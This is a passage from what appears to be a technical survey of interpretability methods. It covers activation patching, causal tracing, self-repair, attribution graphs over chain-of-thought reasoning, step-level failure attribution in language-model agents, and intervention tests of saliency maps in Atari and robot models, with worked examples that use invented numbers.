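2. Run it on an altered prompt with the same number of tokens, and compute $D_{\text{altered}}$.
3. Run the altered prompt again, but overwrite the vector at one layer $l$ and position $i$ with the saved one. Let the later layers compute as usual, and record the score $D_{l,i}$.
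4. Compute the share of the score that the copy restored:

$$r_{l,i} = \frac{D_{l,i} - D_{\text{altered}}}{D_{\text{clean}} - D_{\text{altered}}}$$

5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for the other layers and positions.

A share of 0 means that the copy changed nothing, and a share of 1 means that it restored the whole score.

In this example with invented numbers, a model has 24 layers and treats each word of the Eiffel prompt as one token. The decision score is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Chicago". It is 6 for the original prompt and -4 when "Willis" replaces "Eiffel". In layer 16, the last position gives "Tower" 0.70 of its attention and "Eiffel" only 0.05. Copying the original run's vector at "Tower" after layer 10 into the altered run raises the altered run's score from -4 to 4.5, restoring 8.5 of the 10 points, or 0.85. The table gives the restored shares for three positions.

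| Position | Before layer 1 | After layer 10 | After layer 20 | After layer 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eiffel | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Tower | 0.00 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| of | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

The information starts at "Eiffel", moves to "Tower" by layer 10 and reaches the last position by layer 20. The attention map of layer 16 shows only the second move. The word "Tower" is the same in both prompts, so it can't be the reason one answer is Paris and the other Chicago. The values in the first and last columns follow from how the experiment works, so they are useful for checking the code.

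Copying a vector from the original run into the altered one tests whether that vector is enough to restore the answer, while copying in the other direction tests whether the answer depends on it. If "Tower" and "is" both carry the content of "Eiffel", copying either vector into the altered run may restore the answer, so both get high shares. But overwriting only one of them in the original run may change nothing, because the other still carries the content.

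In Liang and Pan's small transformer, the answer position attended strongly to the third number. When they corrupted the second number, copying one clean vector at the marker before the six intermediate positions restored all of the lost accuracy, which showed that the marker carried the second number's influence. Copying at the first intermediate position restored about 80 percent, copying at the second restored about 70 percent in the earlier layers, and copying at later positions restored nothing. Yet a simple classifier could read the result of combining the first two numbers from any of the six positions. Information can therefore be present at a position without the answer depending on that copy of it. Perhaps a correct copy at a late position had no effect because the answer position took the wrong value from the earlier positions.

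### Causal tracing of facts

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used causal tracing, the best-known early form of this procedure, in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They ran GPT-2 XL on 1,000 factual statements, such as one about the location of the Space Needle. In the altered run, they added random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens, which lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring only the vector at the subject's last token after layer 15 brought back 8.7 points on average.

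At that position, restoring the output of a feedforward network recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring that of attention recovered only 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that feedforward networks in the middle layers look up facts about a subject at its last token, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt. If so, the last token of the name is a carrier, much like "Tower".

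Later work makes the exact numbers less trustworthy. Zhang and Nanda's ratios for the subject's last token, from the same model, changed depending on how the input was corrupted and which score was used. A high restored share is still evidence that the vector can influence the answer in that comparison, but the share may be different in another.

### When other components compensate

Removing a component can also make it look less important than it was, because later components can compensate for the loss. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in a Google DeepMind language model with 7 billion parameters. For each layer, they measured how much its output directly added to the answer's logit, and how far the logit fell when they replaced that output with outputs from 15 other prompts. For most prompts and layers, the logit fell by less than the layer's direct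 contribution, even though the replacement also deprived later layers of input they might need.

In one example, removing attention layer 18 increased attention layer 20's contribution to the answer. Some later feedforward networks that normally lowered the answer's logit also lowered it by less. Suppose a head adds 3 to the decision score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 1. Removing the head also removes the neuron's response, so the score falls by only 2.

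*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found neurons of this kind in the final layers of small models. In one case, about 1,000 neurons accounted for half of the total change in the layer's direct effects after a single head was removed. Many other neurons changed a little, so the paper suggests that further mechanisms may be involved.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that this compensation doesn't switch on when something breaks. They gave four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters pairs of true and false statements and asked for a verdict. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers weakened the signal in those neurons step by step and measured the contribution $E_r$ of later units. Within the range of natural values, it followed a straight line:

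$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

Here $\lambda$ is the strength of the signal, which is 1 for its original value, -1 for its value on the opposite statement, and 0 for the midpoint. The term $\text{own}_r$ is what the unit contributes at the midpoint. If $\text{own}_r$ is 0.5 and the slope $\gamma_r$ is -1.5, the unit contributes -1 in the unmodified model and 2 after a full swap. The unit responds to the signal by the same rule throughout, even though the change can look like a backup mechanism activating.

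Of the 81 later units tested, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, 52 of them negative. Lines fitted at three strengths also predicted the results at two intermediate strengths well. Ahmad and colleagues chose units whose output weights favour or suppress words for truth and falsity, so these proportions don't show how common compensation is elsewhere. The result is good evidence for a standing response on this task, but it doesn't rule out other mechanisms in factual recall, where McGrath and colleagues removed whole layers.

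Removing a carrier may have little effect even if the model used it, so anyone testing a map needs to measure the later components' contributions before and after the removal.

### Attribution graphs over generated text

Patching traces influence through a model's layers, while an attribution graph traces it through the sentences or tokens the model has written. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) presents a method called Context Attribution via Graph Explanations (CAGE). CAGE uses an existing attribution method to score how much each earlier token, prompt or generated, influences each generated token. To save computation, Walker and Ewetz work with whole sentences instead of individual tokens.

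If $s_{t,j}$ is the score of item $j$ for generated item $t$, CAGE sets negative scores to zero and divides each row by its sum:

$$A_{t,j} = \frac{\max(s_{t,j}, 0)}{\sum_k \max(s_{t,k}, 0)}$$

It then multiplies the shares along every path from the prompt to the output and adds up the paths:

$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = A(I-A)^{-1}$$

The matrix $A$ covers direct influence, $A^2$ covers influence through one intermediate item, and so on. The sum of these powers ends after finitely many terms because influence only runs forward in the text.

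Take the prompt "Anna has 3 boxes of 4 pens. She gives 5 pens away. How many are left?" The model writes "3 × 4 = 12" and then "12 - 5 = 7". Leaving out the question for simplicity, suppose the base method gives these raw scores, which CAGE then normalises:

| Explained sentence | Scores | Sentence about boxes | Sentence about giving away | "3 × 4 = 12" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "3 × 4 = 12" | Raw | 1.8 | 0.2 | none |
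| "3 × 4 = 12" | Normalised | 0.9 | 0.1 | none |
| "12 - 5 = 7" | Raw | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| "12 - 5 = 7" | Normalised | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The sentence about giving pens away has three times as much direct influence on the answer as the sentence about boxes. Adding the influence that passes through "3 × 4 = 12" reverses the ranking, giving the sentence about boxes a share of $0.1 + 0.6 \times 0.9 = 0.64$ and the sentence about giving pens away a share of $0.3 + 0.6 \times 0.1 = 0.36$.

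Walker and Ewetz compared CAGE with what they call row attribution, which adds up the direct prompt scores for the sentences being explained and ignores influence that passes through other generated sentences. They used Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, Qwen 3 models with 4 and 8 billion, and five base methods. In the Facts dataset, the model repeats some of the Wikipedia claims in its prompt. MorehopQA requires several steps of reasoning over a long text, and Math consists of word problems with irrelevant sentences inserted.

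CAGE improved the scores by an average of 11 percent on MorehopQA and Facts with the two larger models, and by 16 percent on Math with all four. It improved the score in every comparison, though sometimes only slightly. With one base method on Facts, for example, the area under the deletion curve fell from 0.185 to 0.184. The scores are perturbation metrics, computed here from deletion curves over the prompt's sentences. By that test CAGE ranks influential sentences better, but the test doesn't measure whether its paths match the model's computation.

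The paper's larger figure, an average gain of 40 percent, comes from a different test on Math. It counts the relevant sentences whose share of the attribution is between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share. If three sentences are relevant and a correct map gives them 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, only the second counts, so the map scores one third. The test rewards maps that spread attribution evenly, whether or not the model depends on the sentences equally.

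Multiplying along paths also assumes that later sentences use everything that went into an earlier one. If the model writes "Anna, who lives in Leeds, has 12 pens" and later uses only "12", the graph still assigns part of the credit to the prompt sentence about Leeds. Scoring tokens instead of sentences reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because one token's vector can also hold several kinds of content.

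Setting negative scores to zero hides evidence against the answer. Walker and Ewetz found that keeping negative scores could make signs flip along a path, while skipping the division could make values explode. They say that relaxing either rule consistently made results worse, but in their table, skipping the division slightly improved the deletion area for attention multiplied by integrated gradients on Qwen 3 8B, from 0.351 to 0.346 (lower is better).

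### Fixed text or new text

Suppose someone deletes the sentence about boxes but leaves "3 × 4 = 12" in the model's reasoning. The answer 7 may remain just as probable, because the model can still use the 12. If the model rewrites its reasoning without the sentence, it can no longer calculate the 12 and will probably answer differently. Keeping the reasoning fixed tests the sentence's influence that bypasses the written steps. Letting the model rewrite the reasoning tests whether the answer would have changed without the sentence, but this requires repeated runs if the model samples its words.

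*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) keeps the text fixed to explain one particular piece of reasoning. Its method, AttriCoT, deletes one unit at a time, such as a sentence, and records how the log-probability of each later unit changes. A single run measures a unit's effect on everything after it, so the number of runs grows linearly with the number of units. On a perturbation metric for the mathematics dataset GSM8K, AttriCoT beat an earlier sentence-masking method by up to 15 to 30 percent, depending on the model.

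*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives each prompt token a signed share of the change in the whole response's log-probability when all the tokens under study are replaced with a neutral token. It works backwards through the model to divide this change, using the actual differences between the masked and original runs instead of the gradient at the original input. In the earlier example $\min(1, x_1+x_2)$, masking both tokens lowers the sum by 2 and the output by 1, so the slope between the two runs is 0.5 and each token gets 0.5, whereas the ordinary gradient gives both tokens zero.

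When the explained response includes the reasoning, the sentence about boxes gets credit for making "3 × 4 = 12" more probable, but that doesn't show that the answer used this step. In tests on Qwen3-8B, DeltaTrace had the best deletion score on 10 of 13 tasks, but FlashTrace, an earlier method that also follows influence through generated text, did better on the three tasks that required several keys at once. Liang and colleagues didn't compare DeltaTrace with CAGE.

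The same problem arises in conversations, where a model's earlier reply can pass on the influence of text that came before it. *Tokengeist* (2026) repeats the attribution from each such reply until it reaches text the model did not generate. This recovered sources better than a single attribution over the whole conversation.

### Training the reasoning to matter

A trace through written reasoning is useful only if the answer depends on that reasoning. *AtManRL* (Höth, Kersting and colleagues, 2026) aims to strengthen this dependence during training. It lowers attention to every reasoning token by the same amount, then adjusts the reductions over 200 steps to make the correct answer probable again. The tokens whose attention must be restored are assumed to be the influential ones. The model's reward combines a score based on the final reductions with a reward for correct answers.

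They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct in this way and compared it with the same model trained only for correctness. On GSM8K, average reasoning length fell from 186.6 to 104.4 tokens, while the share of problems solved in at least one of four attempts fell from 90.0 to 89.6 percent. On the MMLU exam, length fell from 240.0 to 129.5 tokens and the share solved rose from 78.5 to 78.6 percent.

Shorter reasoning with similar accuracy is consistent with less filler, but it doesn't show that the answers depend more on the reasoning that remains. Höth and colleagues leave that test to future work. Their reward formula also seems to conflict with their description. As printed, it gives 1 to a token whose attention stays reduced and 0 to one whose attention fully recovers, so the sign is worth checking before repeating the experiment. Höth and colleagues acknowledge that the method may also discourage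 useful phrases such as "Wait, let me rethink".

### Cost, comparison runs and misleading traces

Patching takes a separate run for every vector. For a model with 24 layers and a prompt of 1,000 tokens, a full grid takes 24,000 runs, even without separating attention heads from feedforward networks. Jantsch and colleagues designed their propagation method to avoid these runs by covering all components with one forward and one backward pass. One can use such an approximation to choose a few hundred vectors to patch. One can also patch blocks of neighbouring positions first, then split up the blocks that restore the score. DeltaTrace needs two forward passes and one backward pass, although it recomputes some internal vectors to save memory.

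The comparison run limits what a trace can find, just as the choice of replacement limits a deletion test. For example, swapping "Eiffel" for "Willis" can't show why the model answers with a city. Ahmad and colleagues show that the effect of setting a vector to zero depends on the prompt, so zero isn't a neutral alternative. If a neuron has the value 5 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner, setting it to zero corresponds to $\lambda = -1.5$, which goes beyond the false statement. If the values are 2 and -4, zero corresponds to $\lambda = 0.33$, which leaves a third of the signal in place. Swapping in the partner's value corresponds to $\lambda = -1$ in both cases.

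A moderate restored share can also come from disruption alone. Suppose someone copies a vector from an unrelated prompt into the Willis run, and it destroys the support for "Chicago" without adding any for "Paris". The two logits become equal and the score rises from -4 to 0, a restored share of 0.4. Copying vectors from several unrelated prompts shows how much of the restored share this effect can explain.

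A share far above 1 or below 0 is a reason to check the denominator, which is the difference between the original and altered scores. If that difference is only 0.2, a random shift of 0.3 gives a share of 1.5. A prompt pair with a larger difference gives a more stable result.

One can test a trace through written reasoning by editing an intermediate result, such as changing "3 × 4 = 12" to "3 × 4 = 13", and letting the model continue from there. If the final answer changes from 7 to 8, the model was using the written number. If the answer stays 7, the model may have recomputed the product from the prompt, so the path through the written 12 was not necessary, even if its share in the graph was large.

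## Decisions spread over the steps of an agent

An agent that books a flight to the wrong city may have made its mistake when it searched for the airport, several steps before it paid. An attention or saliency map of the payment step scores only the tokens in the model's input at that step, so even an accurate map can fail to show why the task failed.

### The agent loop

Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, in *Toward Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Agents*, describe an agent as a loop of perception, memory, decision and response from the environment. In slightly simplified notation, with $E_t$ for the state of the environment at step $t$, the loop is

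$$o_t = g(E_t), \qquad M_t = u(M_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t), \qquad a_t = \pi(M_t), \qquad E_{t+1} = f(E_t, a_t)$$

At step $t$, the agent receives an observation $o_t$, such as the text of a web page, and adds it and its own last action to its memory $M_t$. It then uses its policy $\pi$ to choose an action $a_t$ based on $M_t$ (attention weights are also written $a$, but with two indices). The action changes the environment, which produces the next observation. The sequence $o_1, a_1, o_2, a_2, \ldots$ is the trajectory. In an agent built on a language model, $M_t$ is the prompt at step $t$ and $\pi$ is the model.

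A token map explains one use of $\pi$ at one step. The rules for updating the memory, $u$, lie outside the model and determine which tokens a map can highlight. The web agent that Aghzal and colleagues studied gets a new prompt at every step, containing the task, the current page, the available actions, and a short record of its last three thoughts and actions. The prompt does not include the text of earlier pages. If a misleading sentence on page 2 sent the agent the wrong way, no map of step 3 can highlight that sentence, although it may still influence the agent through its recorded thoughts.

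The environment's response $f$ also lies outside the model. The same click, produced by the same internal computation, can succeed before a website is updated and fail afterwards, and a map of the click can't explain that difference.

### Choosing the step to explain

The developer has to choose a step before computing a map, and the step where the failure becomes visible is often the wrong one. If the developer can restore the environment to earlier states, they can restart the task from each step to measure directly how much each action lowers the chance of success. Let $V_t$ be the share of runs that succeed when the agent restarts just before action $t$, with its recorded history up to that point. The loss at step $t$ is $V_t - V_{t+1}$.

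Suppose a customer asks for a flight to San José and means the one in Costa Rica, whose airport code is SJO. These are invented numbers for a run that failed:

| Step | Action | Success rate before | Success rate after | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opens the booking site | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 2 | Searches for flights to SJC, in California | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| 3 | Selects the cheapest flight | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
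| 4 | Enters the passenger's name | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 5 | Pays | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |

The losses add up to 0.80, which is the success rate at the start minus the recorded outcome of 0. With 40 restarts per step, a rate of 0.10 has a standard error of about 0.05, so the losses at steps 4 and 5 may be due to chance. Only the map for step 2 is worth computing, with the log-probability of "SJC" minus that of "SJO" as the decision score. Adding "Costa Rica" to the customer's request then tests whether the ambiguous name drove the choice.

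The drop in success rate at a step reflects the environment's response as well as the agent's action. If the site's search function failed at random, the success rate would also fall at that step. Repeating the same action several times from the same saved state shows how much the response varies. Restarts also miss errors made after the task is already lost. If the agent then misspelt the passenger's name at step 4, the success rate could hardly fall further, even though the misspelling would have ruined an otherwise correct booking.

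Restarting requires many runs, and on a live website nobody can undo a payment. It takes less work to have another language model read the log. In *From Features to Actions*, Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5 the logs of 50 airline customer-service tasks from the TAU-bench benchmark, but not the outcomes. GPT-5 marked six kinds of fault, such as choosing the wrong tool or departing from the plan. It found inconsistent state tracking, in which the agent loses track of facts about the task, in 52.6 percent of failed runs and 19.4 percent of successful ones.

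These percentages correspond to 10 of 19 failures and 6 of 31 successes, although the paper lists 22 failures and 28 successes elsewhere. The difference was the largest of six on a small set of runs, so it may be partly chance. It also doesn't show that poor tracking caused the failures, since a hard task could cause both. On AssistantBench, a set of 33 web tasks, the same fault was slightly less common in failed runs, but only two runs succeeded. Such a label is still a reasonable way to pick steps to restart from.

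Chaduvula and colleagues also conclude that attribution methods can't reliably diagnose agents' failures, but their experiments don't test this for token maps. In a static task, sorting job advertisements into IT jobs and others, they measured how stable the ranking of words was when they perturbed the input. The rank correlation was 0.86 for a simple classifier based on word frequencies and 0.61 for a small neural network. Stability isn't evidence of faithfulness, because a method that ranked the words alphabetically would be perfectly stable. For the agents, they trained a logistic regression to predict success from six yes-or-no labels assigned by GPT-5, and computed SHAP values for the labels. These values show which labels the regression relied on. They would be the same whichever tokens had driven the agent's actions, because the calculation didn't include the tokens that the agent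 read.

Some methods are designed to identify both the pivotal step and the evidence behind it. *DEFT* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) studies language-model agents that follow written directions through scanned buildings. It uses an explanatory network trained with two output heads that share an internal representation. The mask head uses counterfactuals to estimate when a decision is pivotal, and the action head uses several surrogate models to estimate which visual evidence the decision depends on. On three agents, the method identified both better than the baselines did, and its explanations agreed with human intuition 78 percent of the time.

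That agreement measures plausibility. The visual evidence also comes from surrogates, so it describes the agent only to the extent that the surrogates behave like the agent. A developer can check such a result by changing the highlighted object at the pivotal step and restarting the agent from that step.

### Moving the objects in Atari games

Researchers have run this kind of test for longer on agents that learn to play video games from rewards. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) reviewed 90 papers and found 46 claims, from 11 of them, that used saliency maps as evidence about how an agent plays Atari games. All 46 treated the highlighted area as what the agent was focusing on. Forty also proposed an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with any additional experiment.

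Atrey and colleagues object that no obvious experiment could disprove one claim, that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy. They contrast such claims with a test in the game Ms. Pac-Man, where object maps had suggested that an agent was memorising positions. Annasamy and Sycara added an extra pellet next to a path the agent had followed in training. The agent left the pellet uneaten and repeated its old actions, as expected if it was memorising positions.

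Atrey and colleagues make other claims testable by rewriting them in a fixed form: certain objects are salient, so the agent has learned a certain representation, which results in a certain behaviour. They then change the objects and check whether the map and the behaviour change as the claim predicts. They do this in Toybox, a reimplementation of Atari games that lets a researcher set the position of every object. Unlike the blurring and masking that saliency methods usually rely on, moving a brick in the game produces an image that the game could have shown.

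A change to the game can still alter more than intended. Moving the player, for example, changes both its distance from an enemy and the paths open to it. Causal researchers call this a fat-hand intervention. Atrey and colleagues prefer changes that keep the concept under test intact, such as reflecting a scene about a line of symmetry.

Researchers trained convolutional networks on two games and made three kinds of saliency map for each. One kind came from gradients, one from blurring small regions and measuring the change in the agent's policy, and one from masking whole objects.

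In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. Trained agents often open a tunnel in the wall and send the ball through it, and saliency maps highlight the tunnel. Atrey and colleagues tested the popular interpretation that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels. If it has, the highlight should follow the tunnel when the bricks move sideways. The highlight faded when they moved the bricks left and grew stronger when they moved them right. The paddle was on the right, so they also moved the ball and paddle to the far left, but the original pattern did not return.

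The high scores therefore depended on the tunnel's position as well as its presence. This is stronger evidence against the popular reading than against the map, because if the network responds only to tunnels in some parts of the screen, a faithful map should change when the tunnel moves. Atrey and colleagues also didn't measure whether the agent sent the ball through the moved tunnel, so they didn't test the behavioural part of the hypothesis.

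In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the player must travel along every passage while avoiding enemies. The maps often highlighted the displayed score as strongly as the player. The game plays out the same way each time, so the agent may have memorised a route and used the score to track its position along it. Atrey and colleagues changed the displayed score in four ways: they reset it to zero every 5 to 20 time steps, replaced it with random numbers at similar intervals, fixed it for the whole game, or made it count down from 3,000.

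All four changes altered the agent's reward, typically because it died early, but the saliency of the score followed nearly the same course as in the unmodified game. With object maps, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency was between 0.04 and 0.27. Even these correlations may overstate the connection, because the researchers set the saliency to zero after an early death, when the agent also stopped earning rewards.

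The maps correctly indicated that the score mattered, since changing it changed how the agent played. But they couldn't show which changes would do harm, and the maps alone gave no reason to expect random scores to affect play differently from a fixed score.

Atrey and colleagues watched saliency maps for an agent playing Amidar and got the impression that enemies near the player were more salient, which would suggest that the agent had learned to identify nearby enemies and avoid them. They compared each enemy's saliency with its distance from the player over 1,000 frames, then moved salient enemies closer to the player or farther away.

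From the object maps, the researchers concluded that an enemy's salience had no real relationship to its distance, even before they intervened by moving the enemies. In the blur-based maps, all five enemies were somewhat more salient when they were closer during ordinary play, with correlations between salience and distance ranging from -0.19 to -0.32. When the researchers moved the enemies themselves, the correlations ranged from -0.13 to 0.13, with no consistent sign. The original pattern may have come from something else that varied with distance during play, such as the enemy's place on the screen.

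Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to form hypotheses and interventions to test them. Their experiments covered only two games and one type of network, which is too few to show how often the maps are misleading, and they stress that they chose the model arbitrarily to demonstrate the method. The survey is stronger evidence about practice because it shows how rarely anyone had tested these interpretations.

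The method carries over to language-model agents when the developer controls the environment. Suppose a map suggests that a shopping agent chose a laptop because of its price. The developer can test this by changing the price in the shop's database, which produces a normal page and keeps the price consistent on every page the agent opens later. Editing a single price in the prompt could leave the old price in the agent's notes, and the contradiction might change the agent's behaviour. Atrey and colleagues warn that repeated interventions work poorly on agents with memory, because the agents can remember what they saw before the change.

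### Attention built into the agent

Mott and colleagues made a more optimistic case in *Towards interpretable reinforcement learning using attention augmented agents* (2019). They built an agent that had to use attention to extract information from the screen. A map of this attention shows weights that the agent used, whereas a saliency map is calculated separately afterward.

The maps suggested that the agent used detailed strategies. In Space Invaders, it kept its attention on two places beside its ship that Mott and colleagues called trip-wires. When a bullet crossed one, the ship moved away from it. In Ms. Pac-Man, the agent's attention moved along possible paths, and the agent took a different path when there was a ghost ahead. Mott and colleagues also made blur-based saliency maps and found that their agent was sensitive to areas along its future path, while an ordinary agent was more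 sensitive to the area just in front of the player.

The design limits how visual information can reach the action, so its attention maps have an advantage over those of an agent in which that information can also travel by other routes. But an interpretation of the maps can still be wrong, because the vector at an attended location may contain information from its surroundings, and the agent's memory can carry information from earlier frames. Atrey and colleagues' survey includes six claims from Mott and colleagues, none of which came with an experiment that tested it.

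A researcher could easily test the trip-wire claim by placing a bullet on one of the highlighted spots, then at several positions just outside it, and comparing how often the ship moves away. If the ship moves away equally often when the bullet is outside the spot, it is avoiding bullets in general and the trip-wire adds nothing to the explanation.

### Web agents that name missing elements

Language-model agents are a harder case, because their observations are long texts and no two steps look alike. Aghzal and colleagues ran the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on tasks from live websites. In the prompt at each step, they listed the available actions and told the model to choose only from that list. Across 300 episodes, the model produced 2,071 actions, 32.6 percent of which named a page element that wasn't on the list.

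In one task, the agent had to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on CarMax, a site that sells used cars. It tried to type the car's name into a search box that didn't exist instead of clicking the "Shop" link. In many of its errors, the agent similarly followed a sensible general strategy that didn't fit the page. When the researchers converted vectors from the later layers into words, the words for invalid actions tended to be "Search", "Enter", "Find" or "Explore".

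To find which part of the prompt led to the wrong word, they took the cases in which the agent had written "Search". They added random noise to one part of the prompt, then used activation patching to restore clean internal vectors, one layer and position at a time.

| Part with added noise | Probability of "Search" with noise | Largest recovery after patching |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the element's description | 0.682 | 0.013 |
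| Task description | 0.672 | 0.012 |
| List of actions | 0.325 | 0.360 |

The action list clearly influenced the error, even though the element the agent named wasn't on it. But the recovery of 0.36 is weaker evidence about the route of this influence than it seems. It came from the model's last layer, and adding it to 0.325 gives 0.685. The corresponding sum for the task description, whose largest recovery also came from the last layer, is 0.684. The patch therefore seems to have restored all of the lost probability in both cases. Copying the final vector at the position where the model writes the word would do this whatever the route through the earlier layers. So the recoveries mainly measure how much damage the noise did, and noise in the list disrupts many more vectors because the list is much longer than the task description.

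Aghzal and colleagues conclude that patching could not identify which entries or properties of the list caused the error. This prompt had no obvious word to replace, unlike the one about the Eiffel Tower.

Researchers tried to create a comparison run by removing the valid action that the agent had chosen. Only 38 percent of these changes produced an invalid action. One step later, the agent chose the same action in the original and altered runs 28 percent of the time, and the word overlap between their pages had fallen to 0.52. The runs were on different parts of the website, so copying vectors between them would have transferred many differences at once.

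This rules out a simple comparison of later steps, but an experimenter can still run tests within a single recorded step. They can keep the page and history fixed, relabel one entry in the action list, such as "Shop", and measure how much the log-probability of the invented search box changes relative to that of the valid link. Repeating this for each entry, and then for groups of entries, would show whether the influence comes from a few labels or from the list as a whole.

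### Correcting errors without finding the tokens

Searching inside the model for the responsible components also had limited success. Aghzal and colleagues amplified each feedforward network's output tenfold and added noise to each attention head separately. Most changes had little effect. Those that broke valid actions often produced nonsense, such as a long string of zeros, rather than the plausible search boxes that the agent invented without intervention.

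The best combined change tripled the output of every attention head in layer 22 and halved the output of the feedforward networks in layers 22 to 24. It fixed 8.9 percent of the invalid actions and broke 2.4 percent of the valid ones. Valid actions were about twice as common, so if these rates held for the full dataset, the share of invalid actions would fall only from 32.6 to 31.3 percent. This estimate is probably optimistic, because the change was the best of about 40 combinations.

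The researchers got much better results by training linear classifiers, called probes, to predict from the model's internal vectors whether an action would be invalid. At the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, a probe on layer 18 reached an AUC of 0.80. Given one invalid and one valid action, it ranked the invalid one as riskier 80 percent of the time. Because the tendency to make the error was detectable this early, a map that explains only the word "Search" may miss where the error began.

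The researchers then used a probe to correct the model. At the start of the element's description, they moved the layer 17 vector along the probe's direction for valid actions. This fixed 85 percent of the errors and broke 7 percent of the valid actions. When they changed the action list from JSON to a numbered list, the same correction fixed only 58 percent of the errors. These percentages seem to correspond to 35 of 41 errors and 18 of 31, and with samples this small the exact size of the drop is uncertain.

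These results show that one can predict and often prevent an error without knowing which tokens caused it. They come from one fairly small model on one kind of task, as Aghzal and colleagues acknowledge. They don't show that token maps fail on agents, because the researchers never computed a map and checked it against replacements in the action list.

### A robot whose attention hardly changed

In *STAR*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared attention and gradient maps before and after a known change to models that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. They changed the models' computation, without retraining, to try to make the final layers depend more on the object the robot was supposed to handle.

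Normally, layer $k$ adds an update $\Delta h^k$ to the internal vectors. In the final third of the layers, STAR adds a running average of the updates instead:

$$m^k = \beta m^{k-1} + (1-\beta)\Delta h^k$$

For example, with $\beta = 0.4$, 40 percent of what a layer adds comes from the average carried over from the previous layers and 60 percent from the layer's own update. STAR raises $\beta$ when the robot moves steadily and lowers it when the movement changes abruptly.

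To measure how much layer $k$ depended on the object, the researchers replaced the object's pixels with the average colour of the image and computed the relative change in the layer's vectors:

$$\mathcal{A}^k = \frac{\|h^k - h^k_{\text{masked}}\|}{\|h^k\|}$$

In the last layer of the part of the model $\pi_{0.5}$ that produces actions, STAR raised the strength of the response to the object's removal by 55 percent, from 0.056 to 0.087. However, the attention maps and the share of attention on the object looked much the same with and without STAR. This is not very surprising, because STAR changes what each late layer adds to the vectors and affects attention only indirectly. It also leaves the first twelve layers unchanged, so only the maps of the last few layers could change much.

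Gradient maps did reflect the change. The share of the gradient on the object rose on all five sets of tasks that Zhao and colleagues tested. A robot's movement is a list of continuous values, so they could not compare the logits of two answers. Instead, they averaged the planned actions into a single vector $u$ and used its length along its own direction as the decision score. They held that direction fixed while computing gradients with respect to the image.

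The model plans several actions at once and carries out five before its next observation, so this map explains the average of a planned sequence rather than a single movement. If the robot first reaches for a cup and then turns it, the average may hide which pixels mattered for the turn.

Some of the increase in sensitivity wasn't specific to the object. Without STAR, masking the object changed the vectors 1.81 times as much as masking other parts of the image did. With STAR, the ratio was 1.98. These ratios imply that the response to irrelevant masks also rose, from about 0.031 to 0.044, or by roughly 42 percent. STAR had only a small effect on behaviour, raising average success with this model from 48.2 to 50.1 percent, with a large gain on one set of tasks and slight declines on three others.

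## Analysing latent states over time to find what controls a modular agent

If an instruction at the start of a task determines an action five steps later, something in the agent must carry its effect across those steps. One can look for it by recording the agent's internal vectors at every step and checking when they begin to predict the action, rather than highlighting tokens at the last step. Mahrouk (2025) proposes this for modular agents in *Epistemic limits of local interpretability in self-modulating cognitive architectures*, claiming that attention heatmaps pick the wrong tokens in such agents, while internal states followed over time reveal what controls them. The idea is reasonable, but the article offers little evidence for it, and better evidence comes from simpler networks.

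### Mahrouk's argument

Gradient maps, LIME and SHAP explain a decision by examining changes around a single input. Mahrouk objects that these methods assume that the agent responds smoothly to small changes and that explanations of small decisions add up to an explanation of its whole behaviour. Both assumptions can fail in a modular agent, where one part may determine which part acts next and a slight change in the input may switch the agent to a different course of action. Mahrouk therefore wants to explain the path of internal states over many steps instead of scoring tokens.

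The objection about smoothness applies to gradients and straight-line approximations but not to replacement tests, because replacing a token and rerunning the agent can reveal a sudden change as easily as a gradual one. The objection about time is stronger, because a map of one step can't highlight a token that is no longer in the input.

Mahrouk also describes an architecture that is supposed to explain itself. Its first part is a context graph, which changes with time $t$:

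$$G(t) = (C(t), E(t)), \qquad c_i = (K_i, I_i, R_i, \sigma_i)$$

Each context $c_i$ in the set $C(t)$ holds knowledge $K_i$, an intention $I_i$, a state of reasoning $R_i$ and a salience $\sigma_i$, a number measuring its current importance. The links in $E(t)$ record which contexts refer to or follow from which others. In an agent that books flights, one context might hold the customer's destination and another the payment form.

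Salience-gated attention adjusts the attention to each context according to its salience. Mahrouk gives no formula, but the simplest version would multiply each attention weight by the salience and rescale the results to sum to 1. With saliences of 0.5 and 2, weights of 0.6 and 0.4 would become about 0.27 and 0.73.

The leap operator $\Psi$ moves the agent from one context to a distant one:

$$\Psi(c_i) \to c_j \quad\text{such that}\quad d(c_i, c_j) \gg 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{\partial S}{\partial \Psi} > \theta$$

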